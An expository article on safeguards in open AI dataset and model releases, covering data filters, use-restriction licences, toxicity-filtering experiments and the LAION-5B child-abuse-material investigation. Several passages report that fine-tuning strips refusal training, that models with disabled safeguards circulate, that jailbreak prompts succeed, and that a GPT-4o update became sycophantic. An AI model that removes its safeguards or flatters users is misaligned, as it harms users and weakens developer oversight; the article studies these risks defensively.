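# Harm-mitigation measures in open dataset and model releases: filters and use-restriction licences

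## Open releases and the points where safeguards can be placed

An open release makes an artificial intelligence system's materials available for anyone to download, run and change. These may include a training dataset, which is the text, images, code or video from which a model learns. They may also include the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The release often includes code for preparing the data and running the model, and a licence sets the terms of use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. Many companies publish the weights but not the data.

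Much of the experience with safeguards in such releases comes from four groups. LAION is a German non-profit research network best known for the image collection LAION-5B. The revised edition, Re-LAION-5B, holds 5.5 billion image–text pairs by LAION's count. BigScience was a research collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants. Its one goal, according to *BLOOM* (2022), was to release a large language model publicly. It released BLOOM, which was trained on the ROOTS corpus. BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow lead together, built The Stack, a dataset of source code, and StarCoder, a model that writes code. Hugging Face also runs the website on which most of these groups publish. By its own account, EleutherAI began in July 2020 on a chat server, where volunteers wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It is now a non-profit institute that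 publishes text corpora and models and develops safeguards for open-weight models.

Some publishers of open datasets release only an index of links, and users download the files from the websites that host them. LAION's *Dataset Versions*, the catalogue of the LAION-BVD video collection, lists both an index of 1.3 billion links and a store of 80 million downloaded videos. Links stop working over time. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of the 130 million links tried worked. If a website deletes a harmful video, later users of the index do not receive it, but anyone who already has the file keeps it.

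### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update had made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI had published that model's weights, which were being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could remove the files from the site but could not withdraw or change the copies people had already downloaded.

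The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, so it cannot close abusive accounts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an update to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. They call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release. The Chinese company Z.AI, co-author of that framework, let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then widened access in steps and published the weights last.

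These losses come from the same properties that make open weights useful. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five such properties from earlier research: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run and adapt a model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or to monitor use. Running a model locally, for example, lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines but also lets a criminal work unobserved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore suggests judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The developer has to make this judgement before releasing the model.

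Datasets raise the same problem. BigCode tried to provide a kind of recall by having anyone who downloads The Stack agree to update their copy to the latest usable version, from which BigCode has removed material that people flagged or withdrew. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports 50,200 downloads by May 3, 2023. Compliance depends on the people who hold those copies. Even a diligent holder may already have trained a model on the old version, and the card described removing specific information from trained weights as still an open technical challenge.

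### From raw web material to user

The development of StarCoder, which BigCode released in May 2023, included most of the points at which a publisher can add safeguards. ServiceNow first copied 102 terabytes of public code from GitHub. BigCode kept the 6.4 terabytes under permissive licences, removed the repositories of owners who had opted out, and masked names, email addresses, passwords and keys before training.

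Data selection of this sort is the earliest safeguard and in one respect the most durable. Tse and colleagues observe that a user cannot restore a capability the model never learned, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through further training. A publisher may also rely on somebody else's selection. For LAION-BVD, Hochlehnert and colleagues extracted 4.7 billion candidate links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the 1.3 billion that led to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. They added no safety filter at that stage, reasoning that these platforms moderate harmful content. This is a weak safeguard for the stored videos, because a platform that later removes a video does not remove the copy already in the collection.

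The next stage is training. BigCode trained its base model, which has 15.5 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). At this stage a developer can add refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, or use methods meant to make that training hard to undo. These safeguards are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. But recipients can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that protective methods can at best make this onerous.

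A developer can also ship a content filter alongside the model, a separate program that checks requests and blocks harmful answers. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. Tse and colleagues still see value in it because it prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives developers who build on the model a starting point. BigCode shipped a search tool, also optional, that programmers can use to check whether StarCoder's output copies code from the training data and to find out whom to credit.

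A use-restriction licence limits what people may do with a model but doesn't change its weights. StarCoder's licence, which belongs to the OpenRAIL family, permits free use and modification but forbids a list of uses. Its flow-down clause requires anyone who shares the model or a modified version to impose the same or similar restrictions.

A download gate controls who receives the files, and its strictness can vary within one project. BigCode asks users of The Stack to accept the dataset's terms, but the maintainers approve researchers case by case for access to the 12,000 code samples in which paid workers marked personal data. BigScience opened the full ROOTS corpus only to members of its data organisation, who had to apply to join, and gave everyone else a search tool. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) explains that users can flag passages in the tool that may infringe somebody's privacy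 or intellectual property.

The last point is the hosting platform, the website that stores the files, controls access to them and can take a release down. Because users no longer have to go through the developer to use the model, Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift to these platforms and to the businesses that deploy the models. They also note that when people modify a model and upload the result, the original use restrictions do not reliably carry over.

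### What the safeguards are meant to prevent

Illegal content in a dataset does harm before anyone trains a model on it. The most serious case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to store or share in most countries. Only measures that act on the data or the site that hosts it address this harm, so a licence clause restricting use of the finished model does not help.

Datasets also contain data about people who never agreed to be included. Anyone who searches a dataset may find a face, an address or a password, and a model trained on it may repeat what it memorised. BigCode was particularly worried that StarCoder would output passwords together with the email addresses they belonged to. Masking and opt-outs are meant to reduce this harm, but they must be applied before training to prevent leaks from the model as well as the dataset.

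Offensive output, by contrast, often harms the user, who may not have asked for it. It includes stereotypes as well as sexual or abusive text and images. LAION warns that models trained on its video collection may inherit the collection's biases. Whether such output is harmful depends heavily on context, since the same slur may appear in a threat or in a history of racism.

In deliberate misuse, the user wants a harmful output, such as working malware, help with a biological weapon, or synthetic abuse images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic CSAM. Removing harmful material from the training data may not be enough to prevent misuse, since nobody has yet established when a model can assemble a dangerous capability from harmless material.

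A measure that works against one of these harms may fail against another. In the experiments that Casper and colleagues review, removing data on a whole field of science caused a lasting reduction in models' ability in that field, but filters aimed at toxicity, or at models' tendency to comply with harmful requests, gave no such lasting protection.

### Who meets the safeguards

Ordinary users run the model as released, often through an app someone else built. They may copy a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around refusals), but they do not alter the weights. For them, a filter shipped with the model stays on and refusal training mostly works.

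The hobbyist can modify many models with one well-equipped computer and free software, using techniques such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The motive may be harmless, as when a writer wants a model that won't refuse to write a murder scene. The well-resourced attacker has expert staff, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's, and can try to teach a model what its developer withheld. Tse and colleagues place a third tier, the professional engineering team, between these two.

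Zhang proposes that developers describe an adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, finance and available time. A trained virologist with a laptop and a criminal gang with a rack of servers would score very differently, so developers would learn little about one from a test that simulates the other.

A skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model once and publish the result, which ordinary users then only need to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. The largest models take substantial computing power to run and retrain, so the danger from them is mainly limited to well-resourced actors.

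### How a filter sorts documents

Filters for training data mostly use one of three techniques, or several in sequence. A blocklist is a list of words or phrases, and any document that contains one is removed or checked further. This takes little compute but ignores context. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely each document is to be harmful. The publisher treats every document that scores above a chosen threshold as harmful, so a lower threshold catches more harmful documents but also more harmless ones. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so nobody has to look at the file. It wrongly flags few files, but it cannot detect an illegal image that is not yet on the list.

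Three numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of all harmful documents that the filter removes. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless documents that it removes by mistake. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really are harmful. Precision depends on the filter and also on the base rate, which is how common harmful documents are to begin with. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

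precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Take a billion documents, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |
| All documents | 10,940,000 | 989,060,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Precision is 950,000 out of 10.94 million, or just under 9%. More than nine in ten of the removed documents are harmless, although the filter wrongly removes only 1% of harmless documents. If 10% of the collection were harmful, the same filter would reach a precision of 91%. With the original 0.1% harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half of the removed documents to be harmful.

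The effect of wrongly removing harmless documents depends on which ones the filter removes. A 1% loss spread evenly across the dataset would hardly affect a model, but errors tend to cluster in text that resembles the target, such as sexual health advice for a filter aimed at pornography or ordinary biology for one aimed at weapons. Human review of everything the filter flags is rarely practical. At ten seconds each, 10.94 million documents would take about 30,000 hours to review, or a year's work for 15 people.

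Recall is also hard to measure when harm is rare. A random sample of 10,000 documents from this collection would contain about ten harmful ones, too few to tell a filter with 95% recall from one with 80%. How much the 50,000 remaining harmful documents matter depends on the type of harm. Each illegal image is an offence against a real child, whereas the concern with passages on a dangerous technique is whether together they are enough to teach it to a model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

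## Filtering toxic and sexual text out of training corpora

Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They first discarded text that did not look like English prose, such as pages with fewer than five sentences. They then dropped every page that contained even one word from a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". This kind of filter has no threshold to adjust. The list was compiled to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where wrongly blocking a harmless word matters little.

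### What C4's word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept, as one would expect, since a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word.

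Researchers grouped a random sample of 100,000 pages flagged by the list into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. If sexual text were the only target, the list's precision would be under a third, but the list was also meant to catch hateful and abusive text, so the true figure may be higher.

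Among 22 terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, those for sexual orientation had the strongest statistical link to removal. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

The largest disparities were between dialects. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The labels are rough because they come from a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data, and they describe a page's wording, not its author. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were in White-aligned English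 and 0.07% in African American English. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on such a corpus to work badly for the people it leaves out, and they advised against any use of blocklists to filter web text. They also pointed out that people can write hateful text without using any listed word.

### The narrower filter in ROOTS

BigScience used word lists too, but its filter measured the share of a document's words that were on the list, so a single match was not enough to remove a document. It targeted pornographic spam, which often consists of little more than search terms. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) gives the instructions for building the lists. Contributors kept only words that people use systematically in a sexual context. They removed all words with a medical, scientific or everyday use, all insults, and all words for race or sexual orientation.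 Native speakers then chose the cut-off for their own language after looking at sample documents. The filter removed about 1% of documents in each language.

These rules avoid most of the errors that the C4 audit found, but they aim to remove much less text. The lists exclude insults and racial terms, so the filter does nothing about harassment or racist abuse. BigScience also told contributors to favour precision, which means accepting lower recall.

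The filter covered only the 38% of ROOTS that came from OSCAR, an existing collection of Common Crawl text, and only in 13 languages. For the other 62%, BigScience relied mainly on people to choose suitable sources. This seems to have worked at least as well as the filter, since the English pages from OSCAR had a higher share of flagged words than the hand-picked sources even after filtering. Together, the OSCAR filters, most of which targeted repetitive or machine-written text, removed between 5.2% of documents (Basque) and 48.8% (Bengali).

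### Toxicity classifiers

Some developers of open corpora use a classifier instead of a word list. "Toxic" usually means whatever such a classifier scores highly, typically profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit text. The Allen Institute for AI used one for its three-trillion-token English corpus, documented in *Dolma* (2024). The classifier is a small, fast model trained on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Dolma's builders checked how it treated several English dialects.

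*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents a later open corpus, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Copyright status does not indicate whether text is toxic, since old books can contain a good deal of racial abuse. Casper and colleagues count the Common Pile, C4, ROOTS and Dolma among the corpora whose makers published their curation pipelines, so outsiders can inspect and rerun the filters.

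Companies that release only weights often disclose much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found no mention of harm filtering in the reports for the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. Google's report on its open-weight Gemma models covers such filtering in a few general sentences.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran each of seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. Five of the filters target harmful text directly. They located every mention of a person listed in the database Wikidata and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. They grouped the people by gender and by origin, where "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in the West.

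| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

They conclude that these filters systematically reduce the presence of women. The table supports this for C4's list, Dolma's classifier and profanity-check, an open-source tool. But for the Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, the gap is about five mentions in a sample with 22,000 mentions of Western women. Part of the difference also reflects the filters' purpose, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The method counts only people prominent enough to have a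 Wikidata entry, so it does not measure how the filters affect text about everyone else.

Different filters flag different text, which matters for a publisher choosing one. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. C4's list mostly matched sexual words, while the Hatebase list mostly matched words about race and women, and its five most frequent matches included "married to". Two publishers who both report filtering toxic text may have removed largely different text.

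The remaining two filters in the test select for quality, keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia or the web pages that Reddit users recommend. They remove little toxic text. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of sentences but kept about 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

All these figures describe the data, but measuring how filtering affects a model requires training one model on each version of a corpus and comparing them. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. For the toxicity experiments, they started from C4 without its word-list filter, scored each document from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, and removed those above a threshold. They also tested the original word-list filter and an inverse filter that removes the least toxic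 documents.

They tested each model in three ways. First, they gave it the openings of real web texts, some toxic and some not, and sampled 25 continuations of each to see whether any were toxic. Then they fine-tuned it on labelled examples and measured how well it recognised toxic text. Finally, they tested it on about 30 sets of questions from many fields. The last two columns give the change relative to the model trained on unfiltered data.

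| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | 84.3% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
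| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | 31.8% | 74.7% | −1.8% | – |
| Inverse filter | 92.2% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Light filtering barely reduced toxic output. Toxic output fell substantially only when Longpre and colleagues discarded at least a quarter of the corpus, and by then the model had become worse at recognising toxicity and answering ordinary questions. The word list removed about as much text as the classifier's 0.5 threshold and reduced toxic output on harmless prompts nearly as much, but the classifier was clearly better on toxic prompts.

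Filtering reduces recognition of toxic text only slightly at most thresholds. At 0.3, the loss came largely from DynaHate, a set of examples people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors. The score on its last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, while the score on another test, Social Bias Frames, fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. Filtering thus weakens recognition of disguised hate speech most, which is also what moderators most need help with. Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter for moderation tools.

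Two features of the design limit the conclusions. The Perspective API both filtered the data and scored the output, so any kind of abuse it misses would have stayed in the corpus and gone uncounted in the results. Stricter filters also left less training text, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may explain the weaker question answering.

They also found that filtering for quality made models 7% to 11% more toxic on their combined measure. Books may be part of the reason. In the Pile, an open corpus from EleutherAI, the books scored high for quality but also had the most profane and sexual text.

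### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most people now use models that have been trained further after pretraining, so a base model's raw output matters less to them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether some toxic text in the corpus might make that later training more effective.

Their reasoning starts from geometry. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

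*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of all others, and a value of 1 means that it shares a direction with another concept. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the most entangled concept cannot score below √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions this limit is 0.43. When Li and colleagues gave that network few examples of one concept, the concept was unusually entangled, and adding examples brought it down towards the average of about 0.8. If the same holds for toxicity in a language model, a heavily filtered corpus leaves toxicity mixed up with unrelated ideas, and suppressing it damages those ideas as well.

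They tested this on Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Every version was trained on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then applied four detoxifying methods: a prompt requesting respectful output; steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it runs; supervised fine-tuning on good answers; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last two change the model's weights. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

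| Method | Clean data, Toxigen | 10% 4chan, Toxigen | Clean data, RTP | 10% 4chan, RTP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic, though only slightly so after supervised fine-tuning. Steering had the greatest effect at about 10% 4chan data and less effect above that. The strong-steering row overstates the method's benefit because the 4chan model also lost more general ability. Its error in predicting ordinary text rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. The weak-steering row is a fairer comparison because the two errors were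 almost equal, at 2.65 and 2.63.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the prompts and steering, which act only while the model runs, and would then have the most toxic model in the table. DPO changes the weights themselves, though further training can undo its effect.

### Rewriting harmful text

A publisher can also keep the subject matter and change how the corpus presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this for SafeLM, a family of open-weight models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores. An eight-billion-parameter model then rewrote harmful passages with context and warnings, producing more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned passages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into short moral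 lessons. They also inserted a marker throughout unsafe passages so that, when the model generates text, the software can steer away from continuations likely to lead to the marker.

To see which steps mattered, they gave the models the same kind of instruction training, including safety examples, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning of this sort is known to weaken refusals. The measure was the share of harmful requests with which the model still complied:

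| Training data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---:|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, with markers | 8.4% |

Strict filtering alone made the model slightly worse than no filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The markers had to be there from the start, because compliance was about 30% when the researchers added them only during instruction training.

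The method takes far more computing than checking text against a list, and rewriting can damage facts. In one example from Maini and colleagues, their model turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The portion they print omits the town and the year, and describes the victims hanging from trees, which the original does not mention. The effect on helpfulness is unclear. They report some needless refusals in their introduction, but their test on 300 harmless but sensitive requests found no increase.

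### Whether the findings conflict

Longpre and Li both found that, straight after the main training run, a model produces less toxic output if its corpus contained less toxic text. Li found the reverse only when a detoxifying step followed. Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language, and a model can explain a fraud politely. Their 43.8% figure therefore does not contradict Longpre's finding that filtering makes output less toxic.

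Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues both start from evidence that later training hides harmful behaviour without erasing it, but they disagree about what to do with the data. Maini and colleagues conclude that the publisher should change what the model first learns, while Li and colleagues conclude that the model should learn toxicity well so that later training has a clear target to suppress. In an open release, the better choice depends on which kind of protection survives when a recipient retrains the model. Maini and colleagues tested this only by retraining on mathematics problems. Li and colleagues tested attack prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. Neither group tested retraining meant to undo the protection, which is the main threat to an open-weight model. All three sets of experiments used models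 of under two billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing discussion of AI systems that act against their users' or developers' intentions helped less than adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well. Many of these documents describe a system considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The paper suggests that filtering out the most harmful examples may still be worthwhile.

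Toxicity may also be an unusually hard target for filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers removed medical text from the training data and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with individual medical tokens removed learned to refuse at least as well as an unfiltered model, while refusal generalised poorly in a model trained with whole documents removed. The proposed explanation is that a model without medical training can use unfamiliar terms as a signal to refuse. Toxic text lacks this signal because it consists mostly of words the model has already seen in harmless contexts.

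## Filtering images: LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

Image filters rely on captions, file fingerprints or models trained to recognise what a picture shows, because a photograph can't be checked against a word list. LAION relied mostly on such models when it built LAION-5B, its 2022 collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned images. Parts of that collection were used to train Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text descriptions.

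### How LAION chose the images

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they started with Common Crawl and extracted every image link that had alt-text, the description a website supplies for people who cannot see the picture. About 300 small rented machines downloaded the images. The software discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, then tested whether each caption matched its picture.

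That test used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image–text pairs. CLIP turns an image or a text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Its training pulls the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

LAION filtered image-text pairs by the cosine similarity between their CLIP image and text embeddings, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they have nothing in common. It dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which removed around 90% of the original 50 billion images.

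The cut-off tests only whether text and picture match, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption passes. LAION therefore trained a separate classifier, also based on CLIP embeddings, to give every image an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1 for pornographic or sexualised content. Another classifier, Q16, screened for other disturbing material, such as depictions of harm or degradation.

The unsafe classifier flagged 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million, and LAION left most of them in. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to encourage research on dataset curation and thought users should decide what to exclude, since their tasks differ. They warned that the labels could not produce a truly safe subset and recommended the dataset for academic research only. LAION did try to remove suspected illegal images, again using CLIP embeddings.

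Labelling lawful pornography rather than removing it is defensible, because people building moderation tools need examples of what the tools should catch. But it leaves the filtering to whoever trains a model on the data, and the score doesn't protect developers who ignore it. Labelling does not work for CSAM, because storing the images is itself a crime.

### Earlier warnings about LAION-400M

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) had already warned LAION about its labels in *Multimodal datasets*, which examined LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with 414 million image-text pairs. On the public search page, ordinary words such as "aunty" and "Latina" returned pornographic images, and some results showed rape.

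The search software might have been at fault, so they also checked the captions directly. They took all pairs whose caption contained a given word and counted those whose caption or link also contained a term such as "porn" or "sex". They then looked up how LAION had labelled those pairs. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work", and "Desi" refers to people of South Asian origin.

| Word in caption | Matching pairs | Also containing a listed term | Of these, labelled "NSFW" | Of these, labelled "unlikely" |
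|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 164 | 9,327 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 918 | 4,013 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 273 | 1,623 |

Their list of terms was crude and included "hot" and "adult", so some of these pairs were surely innocent. Even so, LAION's label flagged only 1.4% of the suspicious "Desi" pairs and rated 79% of them as unlikely to be unsafe. LAION had said the label erred on the side of flagging too much.

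Birhane and colleagues also questioned the similarity cut-off. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) repeats their hypothetical examples, in which a misogynist or racist caption would pass the CLIP filter and a reasonable description would fail. Schuhmann and colleagues credit this criticism for the improved labels in LAION-5B.

LAION's staff knew that the dataset might contain illegal material as well. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 chat message in which Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, wrote that they had tried to remove links to such images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

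### The Stanford investigation

Nobody had measured the problem, partly because the law makes measurement hard. In the United States it is a federal crime to search for, view or possess CSAM. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, needed a method in which his team never opened or stored a suspect image. He describes it in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), and the study appeared in December 2023 as Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The work combined five steps:

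1. The team picked entries likely to be illegal, judging by LAION's unsafe score and by keywords. It sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known CSAM. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that still matches after small changes such as resizing.
2. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may lawfully view such images. Its staff confirmed or rejected them.
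3. Using the confirmed images as starting points, the team searched LAION's embeddings for similar pictures and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
4. For images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and passed the highest-scoring ones to C3P. This step could find abuse images that were not yet on any list.
5. The team compared the exact, or cryptographic, hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This works even when a link is dead, but it fails if the file differs in any way from the listed one.

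The search had to be targeted because PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default, and checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken about 37 years. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports the results of the similarity search for one segment of the multilingual data, where 27 initial matches led to 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them, representing 43 distinct images, some of which occurred up to eight times. Repetition in the training data makes a model more likely to reproduce an image.

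News reports give several totals for the study. The largest, 3,226, is the number of dataset entries that its methods together flagged as suspected CSAM. Outside experts validated 1,008 of these. 404 Media also says third parties confirmed "at least 2,000" suspected entries, which conflicts with its own figure of 1,008. The "thousands of illegal images" in many accounts comes from the report's conclusion about what someone with a full downloaded copy in late 2023 would possess.

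The validated entries amount to about one in 5.8 million, far too few to show up in a random sample. They are also an undercount, because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and someone who downloaded the images in 2022 may well have received the ones those links led to. Thiel estimated that the true number was at least 30% higher. His "gut feeling" was two to five times what the team found, but he gave no calculation for that range.

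Thiel thought LAION had made a real attempt to filter out CSAM but had done it badly. It had screened images against words such as "underaged", which is a legal term, and there is no reason to expect CLIP to associate it with a particular kind of picture. He told Hendrix that LAION could have removed all known CSAM while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on December 19, 2023, the day before the study came out. It later objected that it had heard of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. But according to 404 Media, when someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, a LAION-5B engineer took seven months to reply.

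The investigation was possible only because LAION had published its dataset. Thiel suspects that models trained on secret data have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check. He also noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training data.

### Repairing the dataset

Deleting the illegal links and uploading the rest would have let anyone with an old copy compare the two versions and get a list of links to CSAM. Thiel saw no easy way to prevent this and came to think that LAION's datasets should be scrapped.

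LAION (2024) solved the problem by removing tens of millions of other links along with the illegal ones. It announced the result, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. To find the illegal links, it obtained about 14 million hashes of known images from C3P and 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images and gets them taken down. Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had computed hashes of the images in LAION-5B in early 2023 to stop attackers from planting false images in the dataset, so it could compare the lists without visiting any link.

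C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links, presumably because the lists overlapped. The 2,236 include the 1,008 that Stanford validated. LAION also removed links to identifiable photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

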